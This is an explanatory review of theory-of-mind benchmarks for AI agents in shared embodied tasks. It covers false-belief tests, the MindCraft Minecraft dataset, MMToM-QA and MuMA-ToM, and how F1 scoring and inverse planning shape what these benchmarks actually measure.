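# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for AI agents in collaborative embodied tasks: what they do and do not measure

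## What theory of mind is and how a shared task can test it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Psychologists began testing it in the 1970s, first in a chimpanzee and then in children. AI researchers now test it in systems that must work with a human or artificial partner. Some of their benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) use embodied tasks, in which agents perceive, move and change objects in a physical or simulated space. For instance, *MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) paused pairs of people every 75 seconds during a Minecraft game and asked them about their own and each other's knowledge and current task. Newer benchmarks put language models in simulated houses and score their actions as well as their answers.

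The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called such a system of inferences a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them can help predict what another creature will do. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, by showing her short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it.

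Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the experiment could not prove this, because Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done in the cage herself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out a deeper difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) retell in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. We can often predict what someone will do from the state of the world alone, without any insight into their mind. If there is chocolate in the basket and a hungry person is looking for food, a good guess is that they will go to the basket. A proper test needs a case in which the person's state of mind and the state of the world lead to different predictions.

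### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The test question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

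The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved and so has a false belief about where it is. A child who tracks what Maxi believes will answer correctly, while one who tracks only the chocolate will say "the drawer". If Maxi had watched the move, both children would have said "the drawer", and the experimenter would have learned very little about how they reason.

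In Wimmer and Perner's original study, none of the three- to four-year-olds got both stories right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Forgetting explains few of the errors, because the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the original location only about a fifth of the time. The stories then continued with the character wanting either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had got the belief right worked out 85% of the time that he would send the friend to the old, empty location and the rival, by mistake, to the real one.

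Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies of this kind. Preschool children moved from below chance to above it as they grew, across countries and many variations of the task. Younger children score below chance because they often insist that Maxi will go where the chocolate really is, whereas a child who was merely confused would guess and score near chance. Experimenters also ask control questions, such as where the chocolate is now and where Maxi first put it, to distinguish a child who did not follow the story from one who cannot attribute a belief.

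Bloom and German doubted that even this was enough. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an outdated photograph, which involves no beliefs, so failing the test may have little to do with understanding minds. Children too young to pass can still behave as if they keep track of what others know. In a study by Daniela O'Neill that Bloom and German cite, two-year-olds wanted help getting a toy down from a high shelf. They were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Ignorance may be easier to grasp than a mistaken belief, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, these toddlers adapted to a partner's knowledge at an age when they could not have answered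 a question about Maxi.

### A mug, a cupboard and two partners

Suppose two partners, A and B, have to set a table together. Both have seen a mug in the cupboard. B leaves the room, A moves the mug to the sideboard, and B returns.

Neither partner can see everything at once, which is called partial observability. Here it leads to an information asymmetry, meaning that the agents have seen, been told or know how to do different things. In this case, A saw the move and B did not. The asymmetry can also be in skills, as it would be if only B could reach the plates. Bara and colleagues included both kinds in their games. Each player held part of a recipe, and in many games each also had tools that the other lacked.

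A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as B's belief that the mug is in the cupboard. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief, such as A's belief that B believes the mug is in the cupboard. A second-order belief can also be false, for example if B was watching through the glass in the door and A didn't notice. B then knows where the mug is, but A expects B to go to the cupboard. Beliefs can be nested further, though Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four layers, beyond which people become uncomfortable.

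Some benchmarks write these layers as formulas. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses K for "knows that", so K_B(the mug is on the sideboard) means that B knows where the mug is, and K_A(K_B(the mug is on the sideboard)) means that A knows B knows it. The epistemic depth of a goal is the number of nested K's. An agent counts as knowing a fact if it has seen it or received it in a message. A computer can check this rule easily, but the rule does not account for a partner who forgot the message or did not believe it.

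Common ground is what partners jointly take to be known. In the story with the glass door, A and B both know where the mug is, but its location is not common ground because A does not know that B saw. If A says "I put the mug on the sideboard" and B nods, the location becomes common ground. Bara and colleagues measured common ground more roughly, counting it wherever two players' answers to paired questions agreed.

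### Five things a benchmark can score

We can look for success in at least five places in this scene, which *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls world, access, belief, decision and execution.

| Target | Question about the mug | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| World | Where is the mug now? | On the sideboard |
| Access | Who saw it move? | Only A |
| Belief | Where does B think it is? | In the cupboard |
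| Decision | What should A do or say? | Tell B, or fetch the mug |
| Execution | Does the table get set? | Yes, if the mug and everything else end up on it |

A model can correctly report where a mug is and still fail to track who saw it move. Yin and colleagues tested six language models at 218 selected moments in simulated household runs. At 192 of those moments, Qwen3.5-27B answered every spatial question correctly but gave an incomplete account of what each person had found out.

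A model can correctly identify the information an agent has had access to and still be wrong about what the agent believes, because that information can go out of date. Suppose A tells B that the mug is on the sideboard, and B walks over and finds the sideboard bare. The model would be right to list A's statement among B's evidence, but wrong to conclude that B still thinks the mug is there.

A model can report beliefs correctly and still make the wrong decision, or the reverse. At 26 of the household moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a flawless table of beliefs but, when asked separately where a given person would fetch an object from, named the wrong place. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, made 145 correct choices, all of them alongside at least one mistake in its table of beliefs. A choice about the mug depends on only one of the many beliefs in the table, so a correct choice does not show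 that the others are right.

The largest gap in their results comes from an office task in which five people with partly private calendars had to fit in five meetings. On one matched set of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right but found the lowest-cost workable schedule in only 309, or 67.9%. This gap calls for caution because finding that schedule is a separate puzzle, and a model may understand everybody's calendar and still be poor at solving it.

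Execution is the weakest evidence of theory of mind because it can succeed or fail for other reasons. B may set the table after opening the cupboard, finding nothing and looking around, or may fail to set it by dropping the mug, even though A said exactly the right thing. In 35 household set-ups, Yin and colleagues gave the models a route for carrying an object, and every delivery succeeded, but none of the three Qwen models could then give a fully correct account of what each person believed.

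Even "decision" can refer to either where B will go or what A should do. The correct prediction is that B will go to the cupboard, although the trip will fail. The correct action for A is whatever spares B the trip. A benchmark that marks the prediction wrong because B found no mug penalises good perspective-taking. Researchers use "literal theory of mind" for correctly reporting or predicting a partner's mental state or behaviour, and "functional theory of mind" for choosing one's own actions well in response.

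### From stories to shared environments

Researchers first gave language models the false-belief test as written stories. Early collections of these stories had regularities that a system could exploit without tracking anyone's beliefs. Matthew Le and colleagues exposed these regularities in 2019 and wrote a replacement collection, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes. To try to rule out memorised answers, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

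Tomer Ullman replied by changing small details. In one familiar story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person had only the label to go by. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which describes both experiments, points out in GPT-3.5's defence that a system that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. It is still a good warning that a model may answer the standard story correctly because it already knows the story.

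Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, argued that the problem with story-based tests is the stories themselves. Psychologists put people in a physical or social situation and record how they respond, whereas a story gives the model a summary. The sentence "B left the room, and A moved the mug" gives the model the two facts that matter. In a kitchen, the model has to notice B leave, remember it several minutes later, and perhaps realise from B's walk towards the cupboard, or from a remark like "I'll get the mug", that B does not know the mug has moved. Simulators can also shuffle rooms, objects and routes, which makes memorised answers less useful.

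The researchers cautioned that shortcuts can survive in a simulated world if its designers vary it too little. Their own pilot used a small grid of rooms and only a hundred examples for each task. In one task, an agent called Green moves a ball while an agent called Red is behind a closed door, and the model has to say whether Red is mistaken about where the ball is. The researchers still wrote out the map and the moves as text, which the model read afterwards as an onlooker. Only three of the benchmarks they reviewed, including MindCraft, gave the tested system an active part.

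When a model takes part in a task, its own actions change what its partner knows. If A tells B where the mug is, B should no longer believe it is in the cupboard. Seeing A carry the mug past would also change B's belief. The scorer therefore has to work out the correct answers from what happened in each run, and two models that behave differently may face different questions. Even the path an agent takes through a house affects who sees what. Claude Opus 5.5 got an average of 93.9% of beliefs right after routes it had chosen and 69.0% after routes that Yin and colleagues had supplied.

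### The F1 score

Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the others, so many researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's answers of a given kind are right) with recall (how many of the true cases the model finds). Suppose B doesn't know where 8 objects in the house are. If a model lists 10 objects as ones B can't locate, and 6 of them are correct, its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/8.

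Precision = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60  
Recall = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75  
F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. Scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers. When a question has several possible answers, such as "yes", "maybe" and "no", Bara and colleagues compute an F1 for each answer and average them, giving more weight to more common answers.

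That weighting can give a good score to a model that doesn't track beliefs at all. If 80 of 100 correct answers are "yes" and the other 20 are "no", a model that always says "yes" has an F1 of 0.89 on "yes" and 0 on "no", for a weighted average of 0.71. Simple accuracy has the same problem. Failures on false beliefs are especially easy to miss in an average, because most of what a partner believes is true. Yin and colleagues checked this on their calendars by assuming that everybody knew the real state of every slot. The assumption matched 98.5% of individual entries in the cases with private updates, but none of the entries where somebody's belief was out of date.

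## MindCraft: asking partners what they believe while they work

Bara and colleagues built MindCraft to record people's beliefs during a task. Players reported their own beliefs several times a game. Most earlier researchers had relied on outside annotators, who read a finished conversation and judged what the speakers had been thinking. The dataset is unrelated to Mindcraft, a later platform on which language models control Minecraft characters, and to a 2026 navigation benchmark of the same name.

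### The game

Minecraft is a video game in which players walk around a world of blocks and break, carry and stack them. In MindCraft, two players have to make a randomly chosen goal block, such as an emerald block. They start with a set of other blocks and can make new ones in two ways. Mining means hitting a particular block to get a block of another type, and players can repeat it as often as they like. Combining means stacking one particular block on another, which replaces both with a single block of a new type. Reaching the goal takes 7 to 11 of these steps.

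Each player gets a recipe in the form of a diagram that links materials to their ingredients. The software hides some of the links at random, so the two recipes have different gaps. In one game, Player A could see how to make yellow wool but not what it was used to make. Player B could see that yellow wool goes into cobblestone, and cobblestone into the emerald block, but not how to make yellow wool.

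Each type of block also responds only to certain tools, which the software assigns at random. One player may therefore know how to make a material while the other has the only shovel that can move its ingredients.

Each player sees the world from their own character's viewpoint and can talk only by typing in the game's chat. In one recorded game, a player who lacked the recipe for soul sand asked for it. The partner replied that they did not know how to make black wool, which soul sand requires. They shared what they knew and soon had their emerald block. In another game, one player said they needed cyan wool. The other had the right tool but had to ask for the recipe. The first player explained it and added that one of the ingredients was already there, which made sense only because both could look around the same world.

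The researchers preferred this arrangement to the more common one, where a leader gives instructions and a follower carries them out. Some pairs took on those roles anyway, and one player dictated every step "almost to the point of micro-managing" their partner.

### Three questions every 75 seconds

Every 75 seconds, the game pauses until each player has answered three questions in a pop-up. The questions are paired, so when one player is asked about themselves, the partner is asked the same question about that player.

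| Subject | Question to one player | Question to the partner | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | Have you created blue wool? | Has the other player made blue wool until now? | Yes, maybe, no |
| Knowledge | Do you know how to make yellow wool? | Does the other player know how to make yellow wool? | Yes, maybe, no |
| Current task | Which material are you working on? | Which material is the other player working on? | One of 21 materials |

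A single pop-up may require a player to report their own knowledge and then guess their partner's current task.

Suppose A made blue wool a minute ago while B was looking the other way. When asked the question about blue wool, A says "yes" and B says "no". Because the answers differ, Bara and colleagues count no common ground on this point.

MindCraft tests a model by putting it in B's place. The model gets the video from B's viewpoint, the chat so far and B's incomplete recipe, and has to answer B's question. The label could be either player's answer. A model that reproduced B's false belief would say "no", which would be correct if the label were B's answer. If the label were A's answer, "yes", the model would be marked wrong even though B saw nothing to suggest it.

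Bara and colleagues describe their target in both ways. When they explain the evaluation, they use "the self-reported belief state of the other player as ground truth", which points to A's "yes". When they present the results, they describe predicting what players believe about their partners, which points to B's "no". The instructions in their code repository cover how to run the game and record the answers, but do not specify which answer a model has to match.

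Later work on the dataset favours A's answer. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines all three tasks as predicting the partner's mental state. *Multimodal LLM for Theory of Mind Modeling in Collaborative Tasks* (Thewes, 2024, master's thesis, University of Stuttgart) states more explicitly that one player always provides the correct answer to the other player's question. The 2021 scores were probably calculated this way too.

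If so, the question about blue wool hardly tests theory of mind when the model is in B's place. A's "yes" is about something that happened in the game, and a model could get it right by keeping track of blocks. The other two questions come closer to testing theory of mind, because A's answers are about what A knows and intends.

When the model takes A's place in the blue wool example, it has to answer "Have you created blue wool?" If the partner's answer is always the label, the correct answer is B's "no". The model has to recognise that B missed the event, as in a proper false-belief test, but nothing in the wording indicates that it should answer for B. Thewes included questions of this kind, unaltered, in the text for a language model. A model that took the question literally would say "yes" and be marked wrong because B was mistaken. Training on enough examples might teach it to give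 B's answer.

The "maybe" answer causes a smaller problem. If B heard A mention wool but didn't see the result, B should answer "maybe" when asked whether A has made any. But A usually knows, so the label will rarely be "maybe", and a model that correctly reports B's uncertainty will tend to score badly.

### How far the players agreed

The dataset contains 100 games played by 29 English speakers with some experience of Minecraft. Games lasted from 1 minute 22 seconds to more than 27 minutes. The average was 7 minutes 23 seconds, and the total was a little over 12 hours. A typical game had about four pop-ups. Bara and colleagues also kept the chat, a log of the entire game state, and three videos of each game, one from each player's viewpoint and one from high above.

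MindCraft then divides each game into ten equal stretches and counts how often the paired answers match. Players agreed about completed tasks about 80% of the time throughout. Agreement about each other's knowledge rose noticeably as the game went on. Agreement about the current task changed the most, rising from about 12% at the start to over 60% by the end.

Bara and colleagues conclude that partners' beliefs about each other converge as they collaborate, and that finished blocks are easier to agree on because both players can see them. Both conclusions are plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. Near the end of a game there is often little left to make except the goal block, which both players know about from the start, so a player who had ignored their partner could guess the current task much more easily then than in the first minute. The 12% at the start is close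 to what guessing would produce, since a game uses only 5 to 10 objects.

The steady 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often players said "yes". If each player independently answered "yes" to 80% of the questions and "no" to the rest, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Partners can agree and still both be wrong. If A makes cyan wool, mistakes it for blue and tells B about it, both will say that A has made blue wool. Bara and colleagues would count these matching answers as common ground. The players do share a belief, but it will not help them when they need blue wool. The game log could have exposed errors like this on completed tasks, but the researchers compared the players' answers with each other because they were interested in beliefs rather than in what actually happened.

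A mismatch is also ambiguous, because B may have misjudged A, or A may have described their own knowledge poorly, which is a general weakness of self-reports. Because a "maybe" doesn't match a "yes", a partner who suspects the right answer but has too little evidence counts as disagreeing, just like one who is confidently wrong.

### The pilot with shared and unshared skills

In a pilot of 32 games, Bara and colleagues varied whether the players had the same tools, the same complete recipe, both, or neither. They ran eight games of each kind and rotated pairs through all four so that players' familiarity with the game or with each other would not favour one arrangement.

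| Tools | Recipe | Average chat exchanges | Average length | Agreement on completed task | Agreement on knowledge | Agreement on current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 10 | 4:25 | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Shared | Different | 15 | 6:52 | 65% | 73% | 23% |
| Different | Shared | 22 | 8:05 | 78% | 59% | 44% |
| Different | Different | 28 | 7:49 | 65% | 38% | 31% |

Players talked most when they shared neither tools nor recipes, and least when they shared both. This suggests that the asymmetries work as intended, since players have to communicate to finish. Having different tools increased chat more than having different recipes did. A player needs to learn a missing recipe only once, but has to ask for help every time a block needs the partner's tool.

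Bara and colleagues say that the pairs with nothing in common disagreed the most, which is true of their answers about knowledge. On completed tasks, those pairs tied with the pairs who shared only tools, and on the current task, the pairs who shared everything agreed the least. The researchers suggest that players who need help ask for it, and so become more aware of what their partner is doing. Two people with the same tools and the same recipe can work on separate steps and hardly speak.

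The agreement figures come from too few question pairs to be strong evidence. The reported proportions are consistent with 17 pairs of each type in the games where players shared everything, and 26 or 27 in each of the other groups. If those counts are right, the 23% and 31% for the current task are 6 and 8 matches out of 26.

The full set of games somewhat supports the idea that talking helps. Bara and colleagues counted the messages in the 75 seconds before and after each question. Players who disagreed about the current task had talked significantly less before the question than those who agreed. There was no such difference for questions about knowledge. For questions about completed tasks, a difference appeared only afterward, when players who had agreed talked more. This doesn't show that the chat caused the agreement, because two people working closely on the same step would probably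 talk more and know more about what the other was doing.

### The 2021 models

Bara and colleagues built their models from parts that were standard at the time. For each second of play, a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, converts one video frame of 96 by 96 pixels into a list of numbers. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, does the same for any chat message from that second. Most seconds have no message, so the model gets a list of zeros instead. A gated recurrent unit reads the materials in the player's own recipe one at a time and keeps a running summary.

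Another network then combines these pieces over time, and MindCraft tests two designs for it. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a summary forward from one second to the next, so older events can fade. A Transformer can directly access any earlier second. Both receive only what has already happened. When a pop-up appears, a final network combines the question with this history and chooses among the permitted answers.

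The researchers trained the models on 60% of the games, used 20% for validation (checking and adjusting the models during development) and kept 20% for the test. They gave some models only the chat, some only the video and some both. The table below shows the better of the two designs for each input. The 2021 paper showed the human scores only as lines on a chart, so the numbers here come from the 2023 follow-up by Bara and colleagues, which gives them as 67, 58 and 46 out of 100.

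| Question | Chat only | Chat and video | Video only | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | 0.451 | 0.456 | 0.536 | 0.67 |
| Partner's knowledge | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.58 |
| Partner's current task | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.46 |

All the scores are weighted F1 scores.

Neither paper explains how the researchers calculated the human scores. The obvious method is to treat each player's answer as a prediction and mark it against the partner's, as for a model. If they did this, "human performance" is another measure of how often two partners agreed, and a model that tracked events more carefully than a busy player could in principle beat it.

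The models came closest to the human players on knowledge and were furthest behind on the current task, where the best model's F1 score of 0.085 is very low even with 21 options to choose from. A person who knew the recipe but didn't watch their partner could guess at random among the game's 5 to 10 objects and be right perhaps 10% to 20% of the time, as long as the partner was making one of them. F1 is not quite the same as percentage correct, but the best model seems to have done no better than that.

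The models' answers to this question rarely matched the players' at any point in a game, while the players' agreement with each other rose about fivefold. The models did improve over a game on questions about knowledge, as the players had, but their results on completed tasks held steady and then declined slightly towards the end.

### Does seeing beat talking?

The choice of input makes the clearest difference on questions about completed tasks, where a Transformer given only the video scored 0.536. Bara and colleagues sum this up as "Seeing is believing," since partners in a shared world can watch what has been done and don't need to discuss it. They also think the Transformer did better than the LSTM here because a block may have appeared long before the question about it.

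The problem with this interpretation is that adding the chat to the video lowered the Transformer's score from 0.536 to 0.439. The messages can't have made it harder to tell whether somebody had made blue wool, so a better model would have used them or, at worst, ignored them. This one, trained on only about 60 games, apparently could do neither, so the result may reflect the model's weakness more than the value of conversation.

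Follow-up experiments in 2023 support this reading. Bara and colleagues recorded 60 more games and had seven annotators label the purpose of each chat message, such as asking for a recipe, admitting ignorance or announcing a finished step. The annotators agreed well (0.807 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Models given only these labels, with no video or text, scored 56.0 out of 100 on completed tasks, compared with 53.7 for models given only the video, so the chat did contain useful information.

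The labels also raised the best scores on all three questions: from 53.7 to 59.3 on completed tasks, from 6.6 to 14.9 on the current task, and from 49.4 to 57.6 on knowledge, nearly matching the human score of 58.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. The human score came from the 2021 paper, before the 60 extra games existed, so the people and the models may not have answered the same questions. The labels may also explain much of the result. One label marks a message as announcing a finished step and names the block, and another marks a statement of what the sender is currently doing. The main text of the 2023 paper describes a network that learned to predict such labels, but the appendix describes feeding in an encoding of the labels themselves. If the models received the annotators' labels during the test, people had already done part of the interpretation for them.

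### Two small samples

The 2021 test set has only 20 games, with about four pop-ups each, or roughly 80 question pairs of each type. Bara and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and report narrow margins, such as ±0.015 for the score of 0.536. These margins seem to reflect how much the score varies when the same model is retrained, not how much it would vary with another 20 games.

The validation scores suggest that it could move a great deal. On the question about knowledge, all six combinations of design and input scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on the validation games and between 0.46 and 0.49 on the test games. Models usually do only somewhat better on the games used to tune them, so a drop of about 20 points in all six probably means that the two samples differed, perhaps because "yes" was more common in one of them. With a drop that large, the differences between the test scores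 on knowledge are meaningless, and even the advantage of video on completed tasks needs a larger test.

MindCraft splits its data by game, with a similar mix of game lengths in each part. The paper does not mention keeping the same people out of more than one part. Because only 29 people played the 100 games, most players in the test games had probably appeared in the training games too. A model could have learned one player's habit, such as always announcing the next step, that would not apply to new players.

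Bara and colleagues also report no separate score for the moments when one player had a false belief, such as when A had made blue wool but B believed A had not. Comparing the paired answers with the game log would reveal many of these moments.

### A language model on the same questions

Thewes replaced the purpose-built network with Mistral-7B, a small language model with openly available weights. The model received the chat, the recipe and the three questions as text, and had to answer each question with one word. Some versions also received the video, which a separate network converted into a form the model could read. At each pop-up, the model received all the input since the start of the game again, so it did not need to carry a memory between pop-ups.

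After further training on the MindCraft games, the model outperformed the earlier models and reached the human score on some tasks. Thewes takes this as evidence that language models have some theory of mind, "to the limited extent tested here". The qualification matters because reaching the human score means little more than matching a partner's answers about as often as another player did.

Thewes also tested how much the video contributed. One experiment replaced the real frames with random noise, which should have lowered the model's scores if it relied on the video. The experiments could not confirm that the video mattered, which Thewes attributes to how the frames were sampled and to the training data.

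The best model of 2021 relied on video, while this one apparently managed without it on the same games. The 2021 models had to learn to interpret conversation from a few dozen games, whereas Mistral-7B had already been trained on a vast amount of text. Neither study shows whether a good player depends more on watching or on talking, because each measured what a particular model could extract from the games.

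The language model also never had to separate useful information from small talk, because Thewes saved memory by removing chat messages that the 2023 labels marked as irrelevant to the task. Mistral-7B is far behind the language models of 2026, so its failures would be weak evidence about them.

### Predicting the answers in a recording

In MindCraft's test, the model receives a recording of a game up to each pop-up and predicts an answer. It never moves a block or sends a message, and whatever it predicts, the partner in the recording goes on reacting to the person who originally played. Bara and colleagues call the test "in situ", meaning in the setting itself, and write that they replace one of the two players with the model, which sounds as if the model joins the game.

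The restriction matters most when a model must guess a partner's current task. Bara and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the difficulty of telling what somebody is making from a few actions, and they sensibly suggest that an agent should ask, as the players did. But the test gives a model no way to ask, so two models that make the same guesses get the same score, even if only one of them would have asked at the right moment.

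The test also stops once the model has answered. In a live game, a model that correctly predicted that B can't make yellow wool could explain the recipe, make the wool itself or carry on with something else. The best choice would depend on who had the right tools and what B was already doing. The recordings show how human pairs handled such moments, but a model's score doesn't depend on how it would handle them. The 2023 follow-up came closer to testing this by asking models which parts of the recipe a partner was missing, but it also used only recorded games. In the terms used earlier, MindCraft tests literal but not functional theory of mind.

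## Question-and-answer tests set in simulated homes and Minecraft

Most later researchers kept MindCraft's format, in which a model studies a recording and answers questions about the minds of the people in it. They replaced the human players with simulated characters, because a simulator can produce hundreds of scenes and keeps an exact record of where everything is. The model usually chooses between two or three answers.

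### A cupcake and a wine glass

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 134 videos of a character searching a simulated apartment for everyday objects. The model receives part of a video and a text describing the apartment and what the character has done so far, then picks the likelier of two statements. Half of the 600 questions are about what the character wants, and half are about what the character believes.

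In one video, Emily walks into a kitchen with a wine glass on a table. She passes it, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads towards another. According to the accompanying text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. The model has to infer whether Emily has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The answer is the cupcake, since she could have picked up the glass.

The belief questions give the goal instead. In one, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The correct answer is yes, because she is about to look there.

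Jin and colleagues call this a false belief. A model could work out Maxi's false belief from what he had seen earlier, but Jennifer may never have looked inside the cabinet, so the model has to infer her belief from her movements. In all 200 questions about a container that somebody is about to open, the right answer is that the person thinks the object is inside, so a model could get every one right by following that rule alone.

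GPT-4V, a 2023 model, was right 94% of the time when the object really was in the container and 13% when it was not, which suggests that it mostly answered according to what was actually in the container. People scored about 96% on both kinds of question. Over all the questions, people scored 93.0% and GPT-4V 44.0%, which is worse than guessing.

### Working backwards from an action

Jin and colleagues also built a system called BIP-ALM, which scored 76.7% by using inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts with what somebody wants and believes and works out what they will do. Inverse planning starts with what they did and works out which goal and belief would best explain it:

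P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of a goal and a belief, given the actions. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would take those actions. The second is the prior, which is the probability of that goal and belief before the actions are taken into account.

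Suppose Emily wants either the cupcake or the wine glass, both equally likely at first, and she has noticed the glass. She then walks past it to a cabinet. Someone who wanted a cupcake and didn't know where to find one might do this 40% of the time, while someone who wanted the glass might do it perhaps 5% of the time.

| Goal | Prior | Probability of walking past the glass | Product | Share of the total |
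|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupcake | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.89 |
| Wine glass | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.225, and dividing each by that total gives an 89% chance that Emily wants the cupcake. If people in this apartment wanted wine glasses four times as often as cupcakes, the same action would give only a 67% chance that she wants the cupcake.

The method has to consider Emily's beliefs and goals together. If she had not noticed the glass, she might walk past it 40% of the time even if she wanted it. The two products would then be equal, and her walk would be no evidence of her goal. When there are several actions, the method multiplies their probabilities, so a series of weak clues can together provide strong evidence.

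The probabilities of the actions are difficult to estimate. Older systems needed a planner designed for each setting. BIP-ALM instead uses a small language model that Jin and colleagues trained on simulated household behaviour. The model only estimates how likely an action is for somebody with a given goal and belief, and the formula uses these estimates to compare possible goals and beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a later system that also selects which mental states to include. Its language model can still get the probabilities wrong when several explanations are similar.

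Inverse planning assumes that people act sensibly to get what they want. Simulated characters do this more reliably than real people, who get distracted or forget what they came for. As a partial check, Jin and colleagues had three people steer the character through two new apartments, and report that BIP-ALM handled their behavior as well. But these people were pursuing goals the researchers had assigned, so they had little reason to stray.

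### Helping, hindering and misleading

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second character. Its 225 scenes show two characters who help each other, hinder each other or act independently, and sometimes talk. The video and the text cover different parts of each scene, so a model needs both. The 900 three-option questions are divided equally among a character's belief about the world, their social goal (such as helping or hindering), and their belief about what the other character wants.

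In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping, or she may have been trying to mislead him while wrongly believing that the beer was somewhere else. The scene fits both explanations, so the question includes an assumption about her goal: if Mary has been trying to hinder John, where is she least likely to believe the beer was? The answer is the coffee table.

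The assumption makes the answer clear but also removes a hard part of the problem. If Mary had sent John to an empty shelf, he would have had to work out whether she was lying or mistaken.

People scored 93.5% on a sample of 90 questions. The best general-purpose model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%. Most models could work out what Mary believed when told she was helping, but struggled when told she was hindering. Misreading the video was not the main problem, since GPT-4o scored 50.6% from the video frames and text, and only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions.

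Shi and colleagues' system, LIMP, used GPT-4o for inverse planning with two characters and reached 76.6%. They suggest that a language model is much better at writing a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone than at recognising one. Inverse planning uses this strength, since it only requires the model to estimate what a liar would be likely to say.

### The household tests in 2026

Newer models have closed most of these gaps. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the following percentages of correct answers, with the human scores from the original studies.

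| System | MMToM-QA: belief | MMToM-QA: goal | MuMA-ToM: belief | MuMA-ToM: social goal | MuMA-ToM: belief about a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 96.7 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7 | 91.3 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

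Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard. It adjusts the inverse-planning calculation using only evidence that the character had and that bears on the question. With PIP-ToM, GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the newest models, averages 95.5% on MMToM-QA and 94.6% on MuMA-ToM, slightly above the human averages. The human samples were too small for this lead to mean much, but neither benchmark now shows a clear overall gap between people and the best systems.

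Without help, GPT-5.4 still did no better than chance (50%) at identifying goals in MMToM-QA. An average near 50% can hide a systematic mistake. In 2024, GPT-4V was right only 4% of the time when a character opened a container and closed it without taking anything. It seemed to answer as if the character wanted something inside.

The belief questions were easier. Liao and colleagues tried a simple method that compares each possible answer with the character's own record. It worked on 290 of the 300 belief questions in MMToM-QA and 199 of the 300 in MuMA-ToM, and it got all of those right. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) lists both benchmarks among its "shortcut-free" datasets, which seems generous for MMToM-QA, given the rule about containers.

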